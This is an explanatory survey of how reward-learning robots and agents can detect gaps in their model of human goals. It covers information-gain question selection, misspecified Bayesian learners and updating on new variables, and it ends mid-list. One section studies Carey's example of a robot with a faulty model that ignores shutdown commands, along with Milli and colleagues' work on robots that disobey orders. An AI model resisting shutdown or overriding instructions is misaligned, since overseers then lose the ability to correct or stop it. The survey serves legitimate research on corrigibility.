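# How learning systems can notice that their model of human goals is incomplete, and ask

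## What a learner can be missing, and what it means to notice

Reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from their behaviour. The person might guide a robot's arm through a task, push the arm aside when it goes wrong, or pick the better of two answers from a language model, and the system treats each act as evidence about their preferences. Engineers turned to these methods because goals written in advance tend to leave something out. But most of the methods start from a fixed list of things a person might care about and use the evidence only to estimate how much each one matters. If the person also cares about something that isn't on the list, more evidence of the same kind won't add it.

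Such omissions are normal. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) calls it unrealistic to specify in advance everything that may matter to a person, and concludes that a robot's representation of a task will more often than not differ from the human's. Researchers have therefore studied whether a learner can detect that something is missing and ask the person a useful question about it. Researchers working on language-model assistants face a similar problem, because users leave things out of their requests.

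### The coffee scene

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, with a laptop on the table and a person sitting nearby. Roboticists have used versions of this scene for years. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had an arm move cups from a shelf to a kitchen table. More recently, in *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated an arm carrying the cup past a laptop and a person, with an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractions.

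Four measurements matter in that simulation: the distance to the laptop, the distance to the person, the height above the table and how upright the cup stays. Each is a *feature*, a measurable aspect of a situation or behaviour that a person may care about. A *reward function* is a rule that scores behaviour, and in most of this work it is a weighted sum of features. A feature's *weight* is how much it counts. If a person puts weight 2 on distance from the laptop and weight 1 on uprightness, a path that measures 0.5 on the laptop feature and 1 on uprightness scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. A path that keeps the cup just as upright but passes right by the laptop, measuring 0 on that feature, scores 1.

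The *hypothesis space* is the set of all reward functions the learner can consider. If the learner has a fixed list of features, the space consists of every weighted combination of those features. *Misspecification* means that no reward function in the space matches what the person wants. In one example from Bobu and colleagues, the robot's features are efficient motion, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop, but the person wants the cup kept away from their own body. No setting of those three weights expresses that preference.

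The robot learns the weights from what the person does. In a *demonstration*, the person guides the arm through the whole task. In a *correction*, the person pushes the arm while it moves, and the robot works out how the push would change the rest of its path. In a *preference query*, the robot shows two paths and asks which is better.

### How a choice becomes evidence

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that all of these inputs can be treated as choices from a set of things the person could have done. For a preference query, the set is the two paths on the screen. For a demonstration, it is every path the person could have shown, and for a correction, it is every push they could have applied. A person who presses the off switch is also making a choice, because they prefer a halted robot to the path it was about to follow.

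To draw conclusions from a choice, the learner needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the *noisily rational model*, which assumes that people pick better options more often but not always:

P(behaviour) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to": the learner computes the exponential for every option in the set and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β (beta) is the *rationality parameter*, which says how closely the person's choices follow the modelled reward. For the two coffee paths, with rewards 2 and 1, the probability that the person picks the better path is

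exp(2β) / (exp(2β) + exp(β)).

At β = 0 this comes to 50 per cent, at β = 1 about 73 per cent, and at β = 3 about 95 per cent. As β grows, the chance of an error approaches zero. Only the product of β and the weights enters the formula, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights so that a value of β has a definite meaning.

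The learner always estimates β relative to its own reward function, so the estimate depends on the model as well as the person. Someone who steers carefully around their own elbow will look erratic to a robot with no feature for elbows. A low estimate can therefore mean that the person is careless or that the model is incomplete, which is why some robots use it as an alarm.

### Four gaps

The mildest gap is an *uncertain weight on a known feature*. The robot's list of features includes distance from the laptop, but the robot cannot yet tell whether that feature's weight is 1 or 5. Preference queries work well for this gap. The robot asks the person to choose between a path that stays clear of the laptop but tilts the cup and one that keeps the cup level but passes close to the laptop, and the answer narrows the range of likely weights. Standard methods choose the pair of paths with the greatest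 *information gain*, which is the largest expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty.

An *underspecified feature* is also on the list, but the person's teaching gave too little information about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who demonstrates the coffee task while concentrating on the tilt of the cup and on collisions. Their paths pass the laptop at widely varying distances. They may not mind how close the cup comes, or they may mind but have had no attention to spare. The paper gives each feature its own β, which represents how much care the person took over that feature, and the model multiplies β by the feature's weight. When β is close to zero, the product is close to zero whatever the weight, so every weight fits the demonstrations equally well and the data cannot distinguish the two cases. A conventional learner does not detect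 this ambiguity because it treats the scatter as evidence of a low weight. It then carries the coffee uncomfortably close to the laptop.

A *missing feature* is one the person cares about that is absent from the hypothesis space, like the person's body in the example of Bobu and colleagues. The robot has no weight for that feature, so it can't be uncertain about what the weight should be. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) makes a related distinction between "misweighting", where a reward function measures the right things but gets their importance wrong, and errors in what it measures or where it measures it. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates absent features from features the robot learned so badly that they fail in a new setting. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot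 Behavior* (2026) adds irrelevant features and features at the wrong level of generality, as when a robot tracks distance to the laptop but the person means all electronics.

The remaining gap is *missing information in a request*. A user says "bring me coffee" and doesn't mention the laptop. A system built on a language model may represent laptops, liquids and the cost of repairs well, but it lacks a fact or a wish that the user didn't state. Such a request is an *underspecified task*, meaning that it leaves out or blurs a goal, fact or constraint that the system needs to do what the user intends. The usual remedy is to ask a *clarification question* in ordinary language.

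Software agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step work with tools, often face this gap. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes complete tasks and removes or blurs parts of them. One complete request tells the agent to read a particular file, count its lines and submit the count as a single integer. The version without a goal only names the file and lists some data and tools to avoid. The agent might summarise the file or check it for errors, and neither would violate the request. Another version, of a meeting-scheduling task, leaves out the prohibition on opening protected profiles. An agent can schedule the meeting and break a rule it never received, which is very close to the laptop case.

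Definitions differ on this last kind of case. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) count a programming task as underspecified when the missing information would stop an expert from producing a successful solution. An unstated prohibition falls under Huang and colleagues' definition but fits this one less well, because an expert could do the work without ever learning of the rule.

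### Noticing, asking and using the answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also divide the agent's job into three steps: noticing the gap, asking a question that can close it, and using the answer. This division works for robots as well.

Experiments can test for "noticing" only if it is defined modestly. A learner notices a gap when something it computes or does differs between cases with the gap and cases without it. For example, the estimate of β might fall, or a question might appear after vague requests but not after clear ones. An assistant that opens every task with "any preferences?" asks without noticing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research agents, sorts replies to vague queries into those that ask the user something, those that state an assumption and go ahead, and those that show no sign that the query was vague. An agent that states its assumption has noticed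 the gap but chosen not to ask. Similarly, according to *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022), a robot that detects a mismatch can discard the person's input, learn from it in proportion to its confidence, or stop and ask for help.

Some gaps don't show up in the data the learner has. If the person sits directly behind the laptop, every push that moves the cup away from them also moves it away from the laptop. The robot raises the weight on laptop distance, the new reward function explains every push, and β stays high. The error appears only when the person changes seats. Bobu and colleagues consider this a more basic limit of their approach than the simplicity of their test tasks. They expect it to get worse with richer hypothesis spaces, which can explain almost any single input. They propose collecting more varied input until no single hypothesis can explain all of it.

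The second step depends on the form of the question. In a preference query, the person can only choose between two paths, so they can't mention their elbow. In a *feature query*, the system asks which aspects matter, and in a clarification question it asks for the missing information outright. Either can bring in something new if it points the person towards what is missing, but a question as general as "Is there anything else?" may not get a useful answer.

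Using the answer is a separate skill. A robot that hears "keep away from me" must work out how to measure its distance from a moving person, add that measurement to its reward function and give it a sensible weight. Many experiments test this step alone. In the FLEX method of *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the person watches the robot and volunteers "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then writes the code for a new feature, so the system doesn't have to notice the gap or ask about it. In one experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues order the agent to consult the user, so it doesn't have to decide whether to ask. Good results in such experiments are weak evidence that the same system would have found the gap by itself.

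### Why a missing feature costs more than a noisy weight

If the true reward function is in the hypothesis space, errors in the weights tend to shrink as the person makes more choices, even when each choice is noisy. If a feature is missing, the space doesn't contain the true reward function, so the estimates can't converge to it. Bobu and colleagues point out that methods that carefully track their uncertainty have the same problem, because they estimate which hypothesis is correct but not whether any of them is.

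*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares the two kinds of error. In its model, a person gives an order in each round, and a robot estimates the person's weights from all the orders so far. The robot then takes the action that looks best under that estimate, even if it goes against the order. The paper measures how much more reward the robot earns this way than by always obeying. It proves that a wrong value of β does no harm to a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate (the weights under which the observed orders are most probable), because the mistake multiplies every weight by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. In simulation, a robot with extra, irrelevant features still did better than an obedient one. A robot with missing features disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than if it had followed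 orders.

The proof covers only one estimator in a game of independent rounds, and Milli and colleagues show that a robot which averages over all plausible weights lacks the same protection. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference, but that a learner can avoid this harm by estimating β from the person's behaviour. By contrast, a learner cannot recover a missing feature by re-estimating within its old list of features.

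*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about how much a person can lose when a robot's objective leaves out things they care about. The person's utility depends on L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. The person gives the robot a stand-in objective, or proxy, that includes only J of these attributes, with J smaller than L. All the attributes depend on the same limited resources, so once those are used up, more of one attribute means less of another. The robot keeps increasing the proxy's value for as long as it can.

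The robot can then free up resources by lowering any attribute the proxy leaves out. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. In the coffee scene, the shared resource is the space between the laptop and the person. A robot that scores only distance from the laptop will use all of that space and end up against the person's arm.

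That outcome need not be a disaster if the person cares little about what they lose, but the main theorem gives a condition under which it must be one. Roughly, the condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, usually because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the extra utility it yields per unit of budget spent on it. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that utility and cost are both sums of separate terms and no attribute ever becomes almost free. Under this condition, if an omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising the proxy will eventually push the person's utility down to any given level or below it, however low that level is. This is true whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot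 optimises it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best allocation sets each to 5, for a total of 20. If the system optimizes only revenue and engagement, it raises those two to about 7.1 and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, true utility rises for a while before it falls, so early results would have looked encouraging.

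The theorem describes the limit of unrestrained optimisation, and a robot that spends ten seconds carrying a cup is far from that limit. The theorem also assumes a trade-off between listed and forgotten features, so a forgotten feature that doesn't compete with any listed feature may come to no harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but the robot has to protect many attributes that nobody has listed. In the second, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and sends a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. Human input alone guarantees nothing better than switching the robot off at once, because an inefficient robot could severely reduce an omitted attribute for a trivial gain. They therefore assume an efficient robot,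 which lowers omitted attributes only when it must do so to raise listed ones. If the person always lists the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment, and the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates, each step leaves the person better off until the sensitivities level out. Combining the two remedies leads to the best state the budget allows.

In this scheme, the person does all the noticing. They must see the cup drifting towards their arm and realise that the arm now matters more than the laptop. The robot in the model accepts new objectives but cannot ask for one.

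## Theory of what standard question selection can reveal

If a robot asked some questions about things missing from its list of hypotheses about a person's goals, it could notice some of the gaps itself instead of relying on the person to notice them all. But the standard methods score a question by what its answer would tell the robot about the hypotheses already on the list, so a question about anything else scores zero.

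### How a robot chooses its questions

*Active reward learning* is reward learning in which the system picks its own questions. The robot starts with a *belief*, which gives a probability to every setting of the weights. It generates candidate questions, scores each by how much the answer should teach, and asks the best one. It then updates the belief:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

Here w is a setting of the weights, and P(answer | w) comes from the noisily rational model. The loop then repeats. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the robot plans only one question ahead.

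Suppose the robot's belief contains only two hypotheses, each with probability 50 per cent: the person cares only about distance from the laptop, or only about keeping the cup upright. The robot shows the two paths from the earlier preference query, where A avoids the laptop but tilts the cup, and B does the reverse. The laptop hypothesis predicts A with probability 95 per cent, and the upright hypothesis predicts A with probability 5 per cent. If the person picks A, the probability of the laptop hypothesis rises to 95 per cent. Each update multiplies the existing probabilities, so a hypothesis that starts at zero, such as "the person cares about their elbow", stays at zero after any number of answers.

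### From volume removal to information gain

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, scored questions by *volume removal*. Before the robot rescales its belief to add up to one, each answer has taken away some of the total probability, and the best question is the one that takes away the most on average. For a question with two answers, the expected amount is

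1 − p² − (1 − p)²,

where p is the probability of the first answer, averaged over all the hypotheses. In a driving simulation, this method converged on the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

The formula depends only on the average p and reaches its maximum of one half when p is 50 per cent, whether half the hypotheses firmly predict one answer and half the other, or every hypothesis predicts a coin flip. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a question showing the same path twice achieves the maximum, although the robot learns nothing from the answer. In their account, volume removal worked in practice only because the optimisation tended to get stuck on other, more useful questions. Even those could be needlessly hard to answer. A robot learning how fast to move, with possible speeds from 0 to 10 metres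 per second, would ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

Bıyık and colleagues proposed information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be when giving it, if the robot knew their weights. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give easily. The two criteria compare as follows in the two-hypothesis example:

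| Question | Laptop hypothesis predicts A | Upright hypothesis predicts A | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same path twice | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| A spares the laptop, B keeps the cup level | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| A is better on both features | 95% | 95% | 0.10 | 0 bits |

In simulations of four tasks, information gain led to faster learning. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both criteria on people, 15 with two simulated tasks and 12 with a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each criterion in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. Both criteria take about the same amount of computing.

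The paper adds a stopping rule. Each question has a cost, such as the person's time, and the robot stops asking when no question's information gain exceeds its cost. Bıyık and colleagues also say that their method is limited by the accuracy of its model of the human.

### A pair that differs only in the missing feature

Suppose the robot has features for laptop distance, uprightness and height, and the person also cares how close the cup comes to their elbow. The robot could show two paths that match on all three known features and differ only in how close they pass to the elbow. Every setting of the weights gives the two paths the same reward, so every hypothesis predicts a 50/50 answer. Both terms of the formula equal 1 bit, and the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0. Information gain is never negative, so this is the lowest possible score, and the robot won't ask the question while any other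 has positive information gain.

Asking it once would not help anyway, because either answer multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by one half, and rescaling restores the old belief. But suppose the robot asks ten times, shuffling which path appears on the left, and the person picks the path further from their elbow every time. Under the model, ten identical choices have probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 2/1024, or about 0.2 per cent. Changing β does not change this probability, because β multiplies a reward difference of zero. The person evidently sees a difference that the robot has no feature for.

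To draw that conclusion, the robot needs three things that the standard loop leaves out. It has to record which path the person chose, because the two paths have identical feature values. It also has to repeat the same pair. If it showed ten different pairs of this kind, every possible sequence of answers would have probability 1/1024, and none would stand out unless the robot already had a candidate feature to sort them by. Finally, it needs a way to check the model that doesn't depend on its belief, because the belief never changes. The test is harder with real people, because someone who recognises the pair may repeat their first answer out of habit.

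Volume removal, the older criterion, gives this question its highest possible score, so it could select it. The robot would still learn nothing, because the update discards the answer.

A newer criterion has the same limitation. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues argue that information gain wastes questions on determining every weight, when many different weights lead to the same behaviour. Their method favours questions that improve the learned reward function by some chosen measure, such as how well it ranks paths. It outperformed information gain by up to 85 per cent at learning rewards that carry over to new settings. But the robot doesn't know the true reward function, so the method uses samples from the robot's own belief in its place. If every hypothesis predicts 50/50, the expected improvement is again exactly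 zero. Ellis and colleagues make what they call a mild assumption, that the best reward function in the space predicts answers about as well as the true one does. The elbow pair violates this assumption, because the best available hypothesis predicts 50 per cent where the person is close to certain.

### A missing feature that usually agrees with a known one

In the elbow pair, evidence of a gap exists, but the robot has no reason to collect it. When the missing feature is correlated with a known one, the evidence doesn't show the gap. For example, when the person sat directly behind the laptop, the known feature explained every push. Partial overlap between the features can hide the gap almost as well.

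Suppose the person always chooses the path further from their elbow and cares about nothing else. In 90 per cent of the pairs that the robot shows, that path is also further from the laptop. The robot's model expects a person who cares about the laptop to choose accordingly 90 per cent of the time. After 20 questions, 18 answers favour the laptop and 2 do not. The robot compares two hypotheses:

- "Laptop distance matters" gives these answers probability 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0015.
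- "Laptop distance does not matter" gives them probability 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095.

The ratio is about 1,570 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, which is wrong. If the robot started with even odds, it now gives that hypothesis a probability of 99.9 per cent. The fit also looks perfect, because the model predicts two exceptions in 20 for a person who cares about the laptop and makes occasional mistakes. Correlated features like these have occurred in robot experiments with real people.

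The robot also loses its reason to keep asking. At even odds, another question of this type has an information gain of about 0.15 bits. After the 20 answers, the gain is below 0.0005 bits, so under the stopping rule the robot stops asking if there is even a tiny penalty per question.

The two exceptions are the clue, because a careless person would probably correct a mistake on a second look, but this person will give the same answer again. If the robot showed each of the two pairs five more times, it would get ten more "mistakes". Under the model, the probability of this is one in ten billion if the answers are independent. But a robot that chooses questions by information gain has no reason to repeat these, because it is already sure that the exceptions were mistakes.

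### What a Bayesian learner converges to

More answers of the same kind make the robot more certain of the wrong hypothesis. The general result goes back to Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, which showed that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner's belief eventually becomes confined to a particular set of hypotheses even if the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that the belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. This divergence is the average, over what really happens, of

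log₂(true probability / predicted probability).

The divergence measures, in bits, how much worse a hypothesis predicts than the truth does. In the elbow example, the true probability of each answer is 1. The laptop hypothesis gives that answer probability 0.9 in nine pairs out of ten and 0.1 in the tenth, so its divergence is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits per answer. "Laptop distance does not matter" always predicts 0.5, so its divergence is 1 bit. The difference is 0.53 bits per answer, or 10.6 bits over 20 answers, and 2 to the power 10.6 is again about 1,570. After 100 answers at the same rate, the odds would be about 10¹⁶ to 1. The laptop hypothesis's divergence stays at 0.47 bits per answer, but the robot attributes it to human error.

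"Closest to the truth" means closest on the questions that the robot asked. If the robot showed only pairs in which the elbow and the laptop conflict, the same person would appear to want the cup near the laptop. Kleijn and van der Vaart assume a random sample, but an active learner influences its own data. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study an agent that repeatedly acts, observes the consequence and updates a model that may be wrong. They point out that the agent's behaviour sometimes never settles. Convergence is not certain even with passive data, and Berk gives an example in which the belief has no limit.

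### Choosing questions with a wrong model

In *Bayesian experimental design*, a parallel field in statistics, a scientist chooses the next measurement by its expected information gain. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, simulated what happens when the scientist's model is wrong. In one set of 1,000 simulated experiments, the true relationship between two quantities was a curve with an x² term. When the model included that term, measurements chosen by information gain improved its predictions faster than random ones, though both methods ended up equally accurate. When the model could fit only a straight line, the chosen measurements led to worse predictions than random ones.

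Sloman and colleagues point out that in such a model the information gain of a measurement doesn't depend on earlier results, so the scientist could list every measurement before making any of them. Even a surprising result can't change what the learner measures next. For a straight line, the formula always gives the highest score to one end of the range. The learner therefore keeps measuring the two ends, where some straight line always fits the averages perfectly, and never notices that the curve bends away from that line in the middle.

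Their second simulation is closer to reward learning. A simulated person decides whether to accept gambles, each with some chance of winning one amount and otherwise losing another. The learner assumes *expected utility theory*, in which people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. The person actually follows *cumulative prospect theory*, a more accurate description of human choices, in which people also distort the probabilities. Over 1,000 simulations of 100 questions each, choosing questions by information gain again led to worse predictions of the person's choices than choosing them at random. The learner's model lacks a distortion of the probabilities rather than a feature of the options, so the result supports the worry about missing features only by analogy.

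Sloman and colleagues found that the harm shrank if the learner assumed more noise than there was. In the straight-line experiments, multiplying the assumed noise by ten removed the harm. When they repeated those runs with the original list of measurements, they got nearly the same benefit, so it came from more cautious predictions and not from better questions. For a robot, this remedy means assuming a lower β. If the robot in the elbow example expected 70 per cent consistency instead of 90, the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis after 20 answers would fall from about 1,570 to 1 to about 150 to 1. This caution also slows learning when the model is right.

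More recent work changes the question-selection rule itself. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, name omitted variables as a common cause of wrong models and split the resulting prediction error into three parts:

(best − truth)² + (learned − best)² + 2 × (best − truth) × (learned − best)

"Best" is the prediction of the best model in the hypothesis space, and "learned" is the prediction of the learner's current model. All three parts are averages over the situations in which the learner will later make predictions. No amount of data reduces the first part. The third can be positive or negative. If the truth is 5, the best model predicts 4 and the learned model predicts 3, the two errors have the same sign and the total is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If the learned model predicts 5 instead, the errors cancel and the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

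Tang and colleagues multiply information gain by two other scores. One is higher for questions that resemble the situations the learner will face later, and the other is higher for questions where the two errors are likely to cancel. When the model was wrong, questions chosen by the combined rule led to better predictions than questions chosen by information gain alone or at random. This held on all three test problems: fitting a curve, locating the sources of a signal, and timing blood samples in a drug study. To use the rule, a designer has to know roughly what the later situations will look like and set two trade-off parameters by hand.

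*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) replaces the probability of an answer with a loss function that gives less weight to observations far from what the model expects, and uses the same loss to choose the next measurement. In one test, the learner had to locate two objects by their signals while some readings were corrupted. Standard information gain failed to find both objects, and the new method succeeded. The paper deals with outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, and its method could backfire when the model is missing a feature. In the elbow example, the two exceptions are the only evidence of the missing feature, so a learner that gave them less weight would be even surer about the laptop.

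*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) criticises such loss-based methods as ad hoc and treats the choice of measurement as a max–min problem, in which the designer seeks the best worst-case result. All these methods limit the damage from a wrong model, but they don't identify the missing variable. The learner can't ask for it either, unlike learners whose teacher can name new variables.

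### When a confident robot stops deferring

The same confidence that ends the questions can also make a robot ignore instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown in 2017 that a robot unsure of its goal has a reason to accept a shutdown command, because the command tells it something about which actions are valuable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that this reason can disappear if the robot's model is wrong. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a setting in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows.)

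In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error flips a sign, so that the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ.

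This robot is uncertain only about θ. It interprets an order as information about θ, and no such information can change its decision. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by ignoring it. In 5 per cent of cases, the fault coincides with θ = 1 and the person loses 50, an average loss of 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average however well they give orders. If its designers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the person can get an average of 0.9, unless the robot finds a way to avoid the situation in which the button works.

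Carey's example involves a sign error rather than a missing feature, but Carey expects many kinds of wrong model to cause similar problems. A robot that relied only on uncertainty for safety would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown mechanism that keeps working when the rest of the system is wrong.

A robot's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its list of possible goals is complete. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot which only infers goals from actions can remain unsure even when the true goal is on its list and the person is perfectly rational. Suppose the person does something that is the single best action for the true goal but one of two equally good actions for another. A robot that started out thinking the two goals equally likely then gives the true one a probability of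 only two-thirds. The elbow robot, by contrast, is 99.9 per cent sure even though the true goal isn't on its list.

### A test for missing features

Four months before Carey's paper, Milli and colleagues proposed a way for a robot to use the orders it receives to detect missing features. If some weighting of the features a robot knows makes an order the best choice, a robot that fits its weights to that order alone by maximum likelihood will agree with it. So if the robot would disobey the first order it receives, its features can't explain that order.

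For an initial period, the robot obeys every order. After each one, it fits the weights as if that were the only order it had received, and checks whether the fitted weights would have led it to the action it was ordered to take. If they would have in close to 100 per cent of cases, the robot begins to act on its own estimate once the period ends. If not, it concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying.

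Suppose three paths score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two known features. Depending on the weights, the first or the last path is best, but the middle one is never the single best. An order to take the middle path is therefore unexplainable by these features, and the person who gives it must have made a mistake or care about something else. In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, robots that used the test earned more reward than robots without it when features were missing, and earned as much when none were.

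The test depends on how the robot estimates the weights. A robot that averages over all plausible weights may disagree with a person's first order even if its features are complete, and Milli and colleagues know of no equally simple sign of missing features for such a robot. The test can also wrongly indicate missing features if a careless person often orders actions that no weights would justify.

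This test misses more gaps than it might seem to, because any choice becomes easier to explain as the robot has more features relative to the number of actions on offer. With ten actions and nine or more features, every action is the best one for some setting of the weights, barring coincidences in the feature values. The simulations used ten actions and ten true features by default, so a robot missing one feature would still have nine and would pass every time. A preference query offers only two options, and each answer fits some setting of the weights as long as the paths differ on any known feature. The elbow robot with its 18 and 2 would also pass, since each of its answers can be explained when taken alone.

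Carey found another failure, which occurs when a robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one and represents both as the same action. The person repeatedly orders the good one, and the robot appears to predict every order perfectly. It then begins to act on its own and performs the bad one every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore that order permanently. The two paths that differ only in their distance from the elbow could cause this failure, because a robot that sees only the known features cannot distinguish them.

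When the test does succeed, the robot learns that some feature is missing and falls back on obeying the person, without asking or finding out what they care about.

Theory of this kind cannot show how often real feature sets are incomplete in these ways. Carey's 10 per cent chance of a programming error is an assumption, and so is the 90 per cent agreement between elbow and laptop. Sloman and colleagues chose to simulate people whom no version of the learner's model could imitate. Milli and colleagues drew every feature value independently at random, which excluded the hardest case, where missing features correlate with known ones. Features in a kitchen are unlikely to be independent, because laptops, elbows and table edges tend to be close together. Researchers can learn how strongly such features overlap, and how many of them designers forget, only by studying real robots and the people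 who use them.

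## Theory of learners whose teacher can name new variables

A robot that has noticed a gap in its model still has to find out what is missing, which the learners in the previous section could not do. A person can help by naming a new variable, provided the robot can add it to its model. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how such a learner might spread its beliefs over a larger set of possibilities, when it can expect to discover what it lacks, and which questions would speed up the discovery.

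### Beliefs about a growing set of possibilities

*Unawareness* means that a learner has no representation of a variable or action that exists in the true problem. Unlike ordinary uncertainty, it prevents the learner from assigning a probability. A robot that can't see the weather can still give rain a probability of 30 per cent, but only if it has a variable for rain. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) similarly distinguishes not knowing which state of the world is the true one from not knowing that a state is possible.

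Bayesian updating can rule possibilities out but can't add new ones. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes a rule for updating when the set of possibilities grows. The working paper (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives historical examples, including one of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, unaware that mosquitoes carrying yellow fever were breeding in the bowls.

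The rule preserves the ratios between old possibilities:

p(s) / p(t) = p̂(s) / p̂(t)

Here s and t are any two possibilities the learner had already considered, p is its belief before the discovery and p̂ its belief afterwards. Suppose a robot gives 60 per cent to "the person cares about the laptop" and 40 per cent to "the person cares about keeping the cup upright". It then hears of a third possibility, "the person cares about their elbow", and gives it 20 per cent. The first two fall to 48 and 32 per cent, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. If the robot later rules out the third, ordinary Bayesian updating restores 60 and 40, which is why the rule is called "reverse Bayesianism".

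The rule does not determine the 20 per cent, as Karni and Vierø acknowledge. Chakravarty and colleagues add the assumption that the outcomes of different actions are statistically independent. This determines how the new probability divides among detailed cases, but someone still has to supply the total. They also cite an experiment whose results fit the rule, and a critique that the rule makes no definite prediction about observable choices when a new consequence appears.

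Reward learning poses another difficulty, because the old ratios may result from the missing variable. In the earlier elbow example, the odds of 1,570 to 1 in favour of the laptop came entirely from its overlap with the elbow. A robot that learned of the elbow but kept those odds would keep the mistake. If it had stored the paths it had already shown, it would do better to measure elbow distance in them and reconsider all 20 answers.

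### Searching without a teacher

A learner has reason to search for new variables only if it suspects its list is incomplete. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who assign a probability to discovering something they can't yet describe. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) ask whether a learner with this suspicion will ever find what is missing.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of acting over time, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Halpern and colleagues add an *explore* action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action the agent didn't know. The chance that it does, D(j, t), depends on the number of undiscovered actions, j, and on the number of the current try, t. This chance can rise with each failed try, as when someone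 looking for the power button on a new phone rules out one place after another. It can also fall, as when someone looking for a proof grows less hopeful because there may be no proof.

If one action is missing, the probability that the agent still hasn't found it after T tries is

(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, T)).

When every D is below 1, this product approaches zero only if the sum of the Ds grows without limit. How fast the sum grows determines how long learning takes. In *polynomial time*, the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the number of states and the required certainty. In *exponential time* it can grow far faster, and soon becomes impractical. Four discovery rates illustrate the range:

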